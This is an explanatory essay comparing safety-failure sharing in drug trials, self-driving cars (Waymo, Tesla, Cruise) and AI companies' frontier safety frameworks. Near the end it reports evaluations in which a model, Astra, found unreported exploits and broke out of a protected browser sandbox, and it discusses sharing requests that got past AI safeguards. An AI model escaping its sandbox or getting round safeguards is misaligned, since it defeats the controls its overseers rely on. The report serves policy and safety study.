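Disasters like the one in Rennes are rare. Brennan (2016, *FDA*) reports that companies and researchers in the European Union had run about 3,100 first-in-human drug trials since 2005, and regulators knew of only one other severe incident. At that rate, a company would have to run about 1,500 such trials to expect one disaster, so nearly everything it learns about them has to come from trials run by others.

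The other incident was in London on 13 March 2006, when six healthy men received TGN1412, an antibody from the German company TeGenero that switches on immune cells by binding to a receptor called CD28. All six had severe immune reactions, with long-term consequences for some (Royal Statistical Society, 2007). Staff had started the infusions about ten minutes apart, so every volunteer had the drug before anyone knew how the first would respond.

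The British medicines regulator decided that nobody could have predicted the reaction, according to Chemistry World's *Experts release interim report on UK clinical trials*. The government then asked a group of experts led by Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to investigate. A researcher told the group that, about ten years earlier, one person had become ill after receiving an antibody that bound to CD28 and two other receptors, CD2 and CD3. The researcher had never published the result.

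Publication might not have prevented the accident. Doctors already knew that antibodies against CD3 could cause this kind of reaction, so a reader might have blamed CD3 and thought CD28 was harmless. Cohen and colleagues also point out that TeGenero could have found that its starting dose was far too high by calculating how many receptors the drug would occupy. Still, a single unexplained reaction would have been a good reason to treat one volunteer and wait a day before treating the next.

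Human results were especially valuable here because the usual substitutes had failed. TGN1412 had seemed safe in monkeys. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007) reports that when government scientists added it to blood samples after the accident, it didn't trigger the reaction in those either. (They later reproduced it by fixing the antibody to a surface first.)

Duff's group made 22 recommendations, including that companies and regulators should collect and share unpublished safety results from early trials and laboratory work. TeGenero had filed for insolvency by the time the final report came out. An insolvent company has no reason to keep explaining an accident to competitors, so it helps if a regulator also has the records.

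### What regulators may pass on

Companies have commercial reasons to keep their failures quiet. A published failure may frighten investors, and it can save a competitor years of work on an idea that doesn't work. American law largely protects this secrecy. The FDA generally can't release a company's data on an unapproved drug, or even confirm an application for approval that the company hasn't disclosed. It can use what it knows to halt another company's trial or demand an extra test. It may also release a summary of safety data when a specific issue needs public discussion.

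After the Rennes trial, the FDA announced that other companies' FAAH inhibitors were probably safe, but it didn't explain which differences from Bial's drug made them so. A chemist designing a new one would have learned more from the French report or the paper by van Esbroeck and colleagues. AI developers don't have a regulator that holds the results of all their failed tests, although a few outside evaluators now have access to several companies. Whoever takes on that role will have to decide how much of their reasoning to publish with their conclusions.

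Trial registers reduce some of the secrecy by making companies announce a trial before they know how it will turn out. The United States opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000. Leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would stop publishing trials that researchers hadn't registered at the start, and a 2007 law required many trials to post their results as well, usually within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under the law. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. The law exempts phase 1 trials, the small early studies that include nearly all first tests in humans, so it wouldn't have covered trials like those in London and Rennes.

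The FDA has also begun publishing its "complete response letters", which explain to companies why it declined to approve their drugs. For decades the public usually had only the company's account of what a letter said. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of these letters, for drugs it later approved. That September it released 89 more, including letters about drugs it had not approved, and promised to publish new ones soon after sending them.

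Lurie and colleagues (2015), who worked at the FDA, compared 61 of the agency's letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases. The companies had disclosed 93 of the 687 separate points in the letters, or 14%. In 11 cases the company issued no press release, and in another 13 the press release gave none of the letter's reasons. The FDA had asked for a new trial of safety or effectiveness in 32 letters, and the companies disclosed this in 19 of those cases. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among people taking the drug, which only one company mentioned.

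A competitor with a similar drug would badly want to know about those deaths, and can now read the FDA's account of them, apart from passages removed as trade secrets. But the letters come late, because a company applies for approval only after years of trials. A drug that injures its first volunteers never reaches that stage, so the FDA writes no refusal letter about it.

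## Self-driving cars: cameras alone or cameras with lidar

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, equips its self-driving cars with cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, while Tesla uses only cameras. Self-driving car companies must report crashes to the federal government, which posts the reports online, whereas drug companies rarely have to tell the public when a compound injures its first volunteers. Waymo and Tesla both now carry passengers in Austin with nobody at the wheel, so their crash reports might show which design is safer.

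### What each sensor measures

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light that reaches it from each direction. Unlike lidar and radar, it can read a sign or tell a red light from a green one, but it doesn't measure distance. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their reflections. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has bounced off something about 30 metres away. Pulses in many directions build up a three-dimensional map of the surroundings, even in the dark. Radar works in a similar way with radio waves. Its map is much coarser, but radio waves pass easily through fog. A moving object also changes the frequency of the waves it reflects, so radar can measure speed directly.

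In *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Miller describes how Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar. Software merges their readings into one detailed model of the car's surroundings, and a separate network plans a path through it. After a mistake, engineers can therefore tell whether the error was in the model or in the planned path.

Tesla has to infer distance from images. One way is to compare pictures that two cameras take at the same moment from slightly different positions, much as a person's two eyes do. If the cameras are a distance b apart, the direction of an object at distance Z differs between the two pictures by an angle θ of about b ÷ Z, so

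Z ≈ b ÷ θ

A small error δ in the angle then produces an error of about Z²δ ÷ b in the distance, so the error grows with the square of the distance. If the cameras are 30 centimetres apart and the software misjudges the angle by 0.03 degrees, it will misplace an object 30 metres away by about 1.6 metres and one 120 metres away by about 25 metres.

The other way is to compare pictures taken moments apart as the car moves. This puts more distance between the two viewpoints, but it takes time. Miller recounts that a pioneering camera-only German system of the 1990s needed several frames to locate a car that suddenly cut in ahead, which was dangerous at motorway speeds. Tesla uses both methods, with much faster computers and networks trained on recordings from its customers' cars. Tesla estimates that its cameras can detect vehicles about 250 metres ahead. The networks turn images directly into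 driving commands, so it is hard to tell afterwards why a car braked.

### The engineering arguments

The best argument for having three kinds of sensor is that they fail in different conditions. As with separately written programs, a second sensor is most useful when it works on inputs that make the first fail. A low sun can overwhelm a camera, while lidar supplies its own light. Fog and heavy rain can make cameras and lidar fail together, so their failures are far from independent, but radar keeps working. The supplier Mobileye takes this idea furthest. According to Miller, its robotaxi runs two systems at once, one able to drive using cameras and the other using lidar and radar.

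Tesla's engineers answer that people drive with their eyes, and that road signs, lights and markings are made to be read by eye. They also argue that their system is cheaper. Miller reports that in 2019 a Waymo car might have carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computers, while Tesla's equipment added perhaps $2,000. A cheaper system can go into more cars, which record more unusual situations for training. By 2019 Tesla had collected more than a billion miles of data and Waymo about 10 million.

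The cost argument against lidar has weakened, because equivalents of a unit that cost $75,000 in 2007 were priced at around $500 by 2020. The comparison with people also has limits, because human eyes still cope with darkness better than cameras do, and human drivers crash a lot.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that extra sensors can contradict one another. A metal sign above the road may produce a strong radar reflection while the camera shows a clear lane. If the car relies on the radar, it brakes unnecessarily and risks being hit from behind, but if it always relies on the camera, the radar adds nothing. Aircraft designers face the same problem when two angle-of-attack sensors disagree. However, the disagreement is also a warning, and a car can respond by slowing down or pulling over. A car with only cameras has to detect poor images from the images alone.

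### What companies have to report

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, has required crash reports under its Standing General Order. The order covers two kinds of system. Automated driving systems, such as Waymo's, do all the driving in certain places and conditions. Driver-assistance systems steer and brake, but a human driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla sells one to car owners as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and uses a modified version in its robotaxis.

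Companies must report the more serious crashes within five days, and other crashes of automated systems monthly, according to NHTSA. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 dropped some of the less serious cases. Until then, a self-driving car scraping its underside while turning into a car park counted as a crash, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. The amendment also ended reports of driver-assistance crashes in which the only serious result was that the car needed towing. Crash counts from before and after June 2025 are therefore not directly comparable.

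Companies don't have to report how many miles they drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage anyway, but according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, other companies do not, so researchers can't calculate their crash rates. IIHS wants NHTSA to require mileage reports, and Waymo supports the idea. US Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked for the same in a letter published in June (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They noted that NHTSA regards the order as an early warning of defects and did not design it for comparing companies.

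### Waymo compared with human drivers

IIHS used the reports to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers between 2021 and 2024. The comparison took more than dividing crashes by miles, because human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported, while self-driving companies have to report even small ones.

The researchers removed hundreds of duplicate reports, then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, occurred with the automation switched off or involved no real collision. That left 736 crashes across all the companies. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Under their rule, a crash that deployed an airbag counted, for example, but not one in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22% of the crashes met that standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

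Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or about 1.3 per million miles. That rate was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers, who covered about 222 billion miles in the same places over the same period. Because 64 crashes is a small sample, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. Waymo's cars also had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

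The researchers had to judge which crashes people would report, and a stricter or looser standard would have changed the result. But many people don't report crashes even when they should, so the police records probably make human drivers look safer than they are.

Waymo has since published figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. It reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo chose its own method, but its figure for injury crashes is very close to the one IIHS reached independently. Deaths alone are still too rare to compare, because at the American average of a little over one per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about three in that distance.

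All of this compares Waymo's whole operation with people. It can't show how much lidar contributes, because every Waymo car has it.

### Tesla compared with Waymo

Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025. At first, each car carried a safety monitor, an employee who watched the road and could intervene. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, gives the latest crash count, based on NHTSA's files. It lists 43 crashes up to September 2026, 19 with a monitor on board and 24 without. The cars without monitors had driven nearly 2 million miles, so they had about 12 crashes per million miles.

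Waymo probably had about five crashes per million miles over a similar period. In June 2026, Electrek's *Tesla 'Robotaxis' are not crashing because they are not running* put Waymo's total at about 697 crashes, apparently counting from Tesla's launch a year earlier. Waymo's total mileage rose from 127 million at the end of September 2025 (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2025) to 220 million at the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026), or about 15 million miles a month. Allowing for somewhat fewer miles a month at the start, Waymo would have driven roughly 150 million miles over the period in which the 697 crashes occurred.

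The result is different for crashes that injured someone. Waymo calculates that it had 841 fewer of these than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers (841 ÷ 0.82) and about 185 for Waymo, or 0.68 per million miles. Motorhead mentions one injury crash among Tesla's cars without monitors.

| | Tesla's robotaxis without monitors, in about 2 million miles | Expected in the same distance at Waymo's rate |
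|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes | 24 | about 10 |
| Crashes with an injury | 1 | about 1.4 |

Tesla's cars crash more than twice as often as Waymo's by the first measure, and the gap is too large to be chance. They look equally safe by the second, but because that result includes only a single injury crash, Tesla's true injury rate could be anywhere from a small fraction of Waymo's to four times as high. Tesla would need to drive about 15 to 20 million miles without monitors before the data could reliably reveal an injury rate twice Waymo's.

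Even that one injury is uncertain. It is probably the Dallas case in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. The car drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour, and a rider later claimed to have sought medical care. Tesla reported this as a minor injury with hospitalisation.

### What Tesla's crash descriptions showed

For nearly a year, Tesla marked the description in every robotaxi crash report as confidential, so the public couldn't tell whether the sensors had anything to do with a crash. Waymo, Zoox and the other companies published their descriptions. Tesla argued that rivals could use its descriptions to judge its progress, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*.

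In May 2026 Tesla released descriptions of all 17 crashes it had reported up to that March. Every car had a safety monitor on board. In seven of the crashes, another road user ran into a Tesla that had stopped or was barely moving. In one of these, a bus scraped the side of a Tesla waiting at a red light, and better sensors would have made little difference.

Two crashes happened while a remote operator was driving, after the monitor had asked for help. In one, the operator steered the car into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour, and in the other, into a construction barricade at 9. Three more crashes involved a dog that ran into the road, a car that reversed the wrong way in a car park, and a tyre that burst on uneven pavement.

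The remaining five may be evidence about the sensors. Tesla's software drove into a metal chain, clipped a trailer hitch that stuck out into the street, backed into an electrical pole, reversed into a kerb and brushed a parked tow truck with a mirror. Lidar can measure the distance to objects like these, so it might have helped, though a car with lidar can also misjudge a gap. It is unclear from the descriptions whether the software failed to detect the object, misjudged the distance or planned a bad path.

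These facts make Tesla look better in some ways than the number of crashes alone did, since other people clearly caused nearly half of them. Tesla had withheld evidence in its favour as well as evidence of problems.

The release covered only robotaxis. In September, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two crashes in which a Tesla had stopped in a live traffic lane with driver assistance engaged. Tesla had redacted the reasons. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported that redacted records were still a problem.

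### Why the two companies' records don't settle the question

The sensors are only one of many differences between Waymo's and Tesla's operations. Any of the following could explain a gap in their crash rates:

- A safety monitor can stop a car before it hits something. Tesla's 19 crashes with monitors on board are therefore a record of the software and a person together, and nobody outside Tesla knows how many crashes the monitors prevented.
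- Cities differ. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin, where Tesla's robotaxis have done much of their driving, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one, though on a small sample. The same sensors gave very different results depending on where the cars were.
- Crashes at higher speeds injure more people, and companies don't have to report how much of their driving is on fast roads.
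- Waymo's cars drive only on roads that the company has mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026). Musk once dismissed detailed maps as a mistake, although Miller writes that Tesla has since adopted some mapping. A map can warn a car about a kerb or a lane that its sensors would pick up late.
- Tesla's remote staff sometimes drive the cars. Motorhead found five crashes in which they were doing so, and none in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.
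- Companies fill in the forms differently. In two of those five reports Tesla did not record a remote operator in the field for it, and it listed its own system as engaged in all five. NHTSA has also said that companies sometimes confused automated driving with driver assistance in earlier reports.
- Tesla's fleet was tiny until recently. Electrek counted 31 active cars in June, 14 of them without a monitor, while Waymo had about 3,000. A company with 14 cars can choose easy streets and watch each car closely.

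Tesla's fleet seems to have grown since then. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimated in October that there were 1,000 Tesla robotaxis. The figure may be a rough placeholder, because the agency had used the same number a month earlier for one model alone, the Cybercab. That car, which has no steering wheel or pedals, began commercial service in Austin on 3 September with "a small number" of vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). A larger fleet will soon give Tesla enough miles for a useful injury rate, if the company publishes them, but the other differences will remain.

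Tesla's customers have driven far more miles with FSD than its robotaxis have, but a human driver supervises those cars, and Tesla's statistics are hard to interpret. Tesla reports one major collision for every 2.9 million miles with FSD, compared with one for every 505,000 miles for the average American driver. The senators object in their letter that Tesla counts its own crashes when an airbag deploys, but counts other drivers' crashes when a car needs towing, which happens more often. Tesla also compares its fairly new cars with a much older national fleet. And it counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, whereas NHTSA's order uses 30 seconds. If a driver took over ten seconds before a crash because FSD was driving badly, Tesla would not count that crash.

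### Tesla's driver assistance in glare and dust

The most direct evidence about cameras comes from a defect investigation that NHTSA opened in October 2024 into four crashes in which FSD was on and visibility was poor. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian in Arizona in November 2023.

By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine such crashes. Its report *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains that Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. Tesla also introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, this software either failed to recognise common problems such as glare and airborne dust or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla's records showed more crashes of this kind, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

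Tesla started work on an improvement in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's own analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also thinks Tesla may have under-reported crashes, because limits in the company's data prevented it from identifying them all consistently. NHTSA then began a more thorough stage of its investigation, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and will examine six more recent incidents.

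In July NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency wanted everything connected with "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had handed over earlier. The title suggests that somebody at Tesla valued radar, but the contents are not public. NHTSA also asked how far away the cameras can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and why Tesla had changed a warning about poor visibility from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It also requested Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode, which the Standing General Order doesn't require.

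The investigation gives a plausible account of how a car with only cameras can fail: the view deteriorates, the software doesn't detect it, and nobody slows down. It can't show how often this happens, or whether cars with radar or lidar would have avoided the same crashes. The cameras aren't entirely at fault, since better software might have detected the glare and warned the driver earlier. A robotaxi has no driver to warn, so it has to detect the problem and stop by itself. Miller describes a Waymo car that did this in dense fog in San Francisco, pulling over and suspending the trip.

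### What one can say about the sensors

Waymo's record shows that a car with cameras, radar and lidar can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, at least in the cities where Waymo operates. NHTSA found that glare and dust can impair Tesla's cameras without its software detecting the problem in time. Neither finding shows that lidar is necessary or that it is the reason Waymo's cars are safe. Tesla's robotaxis could turn out to be less safe than Waymo's because of their maps, planning software or remote operators, and a camera-only car from a more cautious company might be safer than Tesla's.

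Companies could run much cleaner tests on their own cars. Tesla's removal of radar in 2021 produced cars with similar owners, roads and software but different sensors. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any tests from before and after the change, and for comparisons between versions. Tesla changed its software at the same time, so the comparison would not be perfect, but it would have fewer confounders than any comparison with Waymo. (Miller writes that Tesla quietly brought radar back in late 2023. NHTSA, however, wrote in March 2026 that FSD relies exclusively on cameras.)

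Waymo could do something similar with recorded drives. It could remove the lidar data, retrain the software to work without it, and count how often the software then detected a pedestrian too late. This would measure the value of lidar without waiting for anyone to be hurt, but Tesla would learn only what lidar adds to Waymo's software.

### Cruise's incomplete account of a crash

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, would also make a good comparison with Waymo. It used cameras, radar and lidar, as Waymo does, so a difference in their safety records would have to come from something else. IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes between 2021 and 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police, but it had no mileage for Cruise, so it couldn't calculate a crash rate.

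Cruise's best-known crash had more to do with software than with the choice of sensors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had not disclosed it at a meeting the day after the collision either, and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise insisted that it had shown officials the full video. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging.

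Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million for filing incomplete reports. Cruise also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

The omission probably did Cruise more harm than a full report would have, which gives other companies a strong reason to be candid with regulators. It also delayed what rivals could learn. Until Cruise described the fault in a public recall notice that November, they had no reason to check whether their own cars would pull over with someone trapped underneath.

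### Why companies keep crash data to themselves

The law requires self-driving car companies to describe their crashes, but engineers learn much more from detailed recordings and from near misses that nobody has to report. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve employees who work with such data at these companies to find out why the companies rarely share it.

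They identified two main obstacles to sharing crash data. First, a useful set of crash data takes a lot of work to prepare and contains clues about how a company trains and improves its software. Sharing it can cause political fights even between teams in the same company. Second, the employees regarded safety knowledge as their company's competitive advantage. Better tools for sharing would therefore not be enough, because the companies lack a reason to share.

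Twelve interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, but the attitudes fit Tesla's argument that publishing its crash descriptions would help competitors. They also help explain why aviation's methods haven't spread to self-driving cars. Waymo and Tesla both advertise their safety records, whereas airlines don't sell tickets by claiming to have fewer crashes than their rivals.

Sandhaus and colleagues propose separating the knowledge everyone needs from what a company can reasonably keep to itself. For example, companies could build a shared library of dangerous road situations for simulators. Cruise could have contributed a scene in which another car throws a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path, and every competitor could have tested its own software on it without learning anything about Cruise's software. The researchers also suggest standard safety assessments, help with the cost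 of preparing data, and having universities hold the data for the companies.

AI developers could share failures in the same form. A company could give its rivals a request that got past its safeguards, without explaining how the safeguards work, and the rivals could try it on their own models. Developers would have to be more careful about who sees the library, though. A simulated accident is of little use to a criminal, but a request that makes one company's model give dangerous help may well work on another's.

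## AI companies' written safety policies compared

A safety framework is a company's public policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Rivals can study these policies without a regulator or a shared library of failures. Anthropic released the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve in existence by the end of 2025. Any learning between AI companies should be easiest to see in these frameworks, because copying text is much easier than replacing an aircraft's speed probes.

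### From a test to a safeguard

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains how Google's AI laboratory sets these thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. The company first works out how a model could lead to severe harm, then sets the threshold at the minimum capability a model would need for that to happen.

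Before first releasing a model, Google tests how close it comes to each critical level. Testers give the model extra tools and computing power, because outsiders may later do the same. Google also sets a lower alert threshold, since a model could improve enough to pass the critical level before the next tests. When a model reaches the alert threshold, experts examine it more closely. If they think it is still far from the critical level, Google may adjust the alert threshold and continue.

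If a model reaches the critical level, Google protects its weights against theft, adds safeguards such as monitoring, and writes a safety case before releasing it. Someone at the company must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google concedes that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Other frameworks have many of the same parts, but often not all of them. METR found that all twelve frameworks it reviewed described safeguards for released models. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for holding back a release, and eight gave conditions for stopping a model's development.

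### Three policies on cyberattacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared what Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had written about cyberattacks. The companies disagreed even on whether to have a threshold for them.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | None | One: enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Two. High: the model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically. Critical: it does much the same against many of the best-defended systems, without human help |
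| What decides | – | Extra harm, compared with a world without generative AI | What the model can do |
| When safeguards against misuse must be ready | – | Before release outside the company | High: before release. Critical: during development as well |

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that AI-assisted cyberattacks could pose serious risks but left the threshold undecided. It dropped the cyberattack category when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. That same month the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), its first report on applying frameworks to a single danger. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has no cyber threshold. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could commit sabotage, and one for the automation of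 research.

The table uses wording from the September 2025 version of Google's policy. The April 2026 revision keeps a critical level for cyberattacks. It also introduces "tracked" levels, which trigger proportionate measures earlier, but none of them covers cyberattacks.

Anthropic does more about hacking than its policy suggests. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cyber work, and that vetted security professionals can apply for one of three levels of wider access. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to a new model because its safeguards against misuse and unauthorised actions such as hacking weren't good enough, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic had no cyber threshold that could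 have required the delay, although its sabotage threshold covers some of the same risks, and the policy allows it to pause at any time.

### How one model can cross one line and not another

OpenAI's testers need to find out what a model can do. Google's wording also requires a forecast of what criminals will do with it. Anterola and colleagues express the expected harm from one kind of attack as

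expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

and the model's contribution as the difference between this figure with the model and without it.

Suppose that without AI, criminals attack one type of target 10,000 times a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $500,000 of damage, for a total of $100 million. A new model can carry out the whole attack by itself, which is enough for OpenAI's High level if the targets are reasonably well defended. It raises the success rate to 3%. If the number of attacks stays the same, the damage rises to $150 million, an extra $50 million. If the model makes attacks so easy that criminals attempt ten times as many, the damage rises to $1.5 billion, an extra $1.4 billion.

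Google doesn't put a figure on "severe". If "severe" meant an extra $1 billion a year, the model would be well below the threshold on the first forecast and above it on the second. Two teams could therefore agree on everything the model can do and still classify it differently.

The tests of Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at its Critical level, illustrate the evidence that a capability threshold requires. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

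The same results would have triggered no cyber threshold under Anthropic's policy, and Google would have had to estimate the extra harm. The Michael Dukakis Institute argued that nobody outside OpenAI can say how "Critical" corresponds to other developers' levels. Outsiders can check a capability threshold more easily than a forecast of harm, but only if they can run the tests. Even then, people could disagree about what words like "many" and "hardened" mean.

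### From lists of safeguards to safety cases

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which contains the High and Critical levels. OpenAI still used those levels to classify Astra in September. Later that month it argued that companies should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In November it introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

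Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Its earlier policies listed required controls for each level of danger. It now considers such lists too rigid for future models and asks developers for "a strong argument" that they have contained the risk. Google also requires a safety case at its critical levels, so the three companies' approaches are becoming more alike than the names of their levels suggest.

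But safety cases are harder to compare than test scores, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

### What twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, scores twelve of the policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

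They then imagined a company that copied the best practice found at any of the twelve on every criterion. It would score 54%.

| Area | Best practice from any company | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 75% | 20% |
| Safeguards | 54% | 21% |
| Finding risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing risks | 39% | 17% |

Even Anthropic could have gained 20 points by copying its rivals' commitments. All of these commitments were public, so secrecy can't explain why it and the others hadn't copied them. The gap was widest in governance, where a company can copy a rival without learning anything about its models. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior executive responsible for risk, three other companies scored 25%, and the rest scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

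The 54% is probably somewhat too high. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involved judgement, and the highest of twelve scores tends to be a generous one. If all twelve companies deserved 20% on some criterion, and the scorers' errors had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would average about 36%. The real gap is still likely to be large in cases like the risk officer, where most companies had nothing.

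Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for dangers not yet identified, and none reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. The frameworks in METR's catalogue concentrate on biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research.

Stelling and colleagues also scored companies on whether they had written down a commitment, regardless of its quality, and they caution that a company may not do what it has written. A company may also do more than its policy says, as Anthropic does on cyberattacks. The scores don't show that any practice prevents harm, so the 54% describes ideas that companies could try but that experience has not yet proved.

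Vague promises are a further problem. Many frameworks say that a company "may consider" an important step or will take it "as appropriate". Anthropic's promises were more specific. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal and extended the deadline to six months. Outsiders can object to that decision because the original promise was specific. They would have no missed deadline to point to if the company had promised only to test "as appropriate".

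California's SB 53 may encourage vague policies. It requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. A company that copies a rival's strictest commitment therefore takes on a legal risk that it could avoid with looser wording. This might explain part of the gap, although the law was new when the study came out in 2025.

### Promises that depend on rivals

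Anthropic's early policies committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February it has separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own, because if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

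It has also made three promises that depend on competitors. Two of them concern models that could take over the work of its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead in building such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- If every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can.
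- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match it, though not necessarily delay anything.

Google's policy also lets it consider rivals' public models when deciding whether to release a model that has reached a threshold for misuse. Google says that if those models are just as capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. By contrast, Google compares a model with a world without generative AI when deciding whether it has reached the cyberattack threshold. Google may also accept weaker security for a model's weights than it recommends if similar models have the same level of security. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI's framework also uses "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what is already there.

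The reasoning is sensible up to a point. If a criminal can get the same help from another company's model, a refusal from Google's protects nobody and may inconvenience honest users. But suppose three companies' models would each help with the same attack. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds no risk, because the attacker could use either of the others, even though removing all three would prevent the attack. Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk against competitors could lead the whole industry to weaken its standards.

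Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. If the company relies on the argument in a high-risk situation, it must report how its safeguards compare with competitors', and it promises to admit when a model poses a serious risk in absolute terms. When the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate trust must approve the risk report. These rules make the decision more visible but don't forbid it.

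Such clauses also undermine any natural experiment, because one company's choice changes another's results. Suppose a strict safeguard allows one harmful incident per million sessions and a lax one allows four. The company with the strict safeguard should have an incident rate 75% lower than its rival's. If it relaxes the safeguard because the rival's model is already available, and its rate rises to three, the difference shrinks to 25%. An investigator would conclude that strict safeguards make little difference, even though the rival's choice had made both companies less safe.

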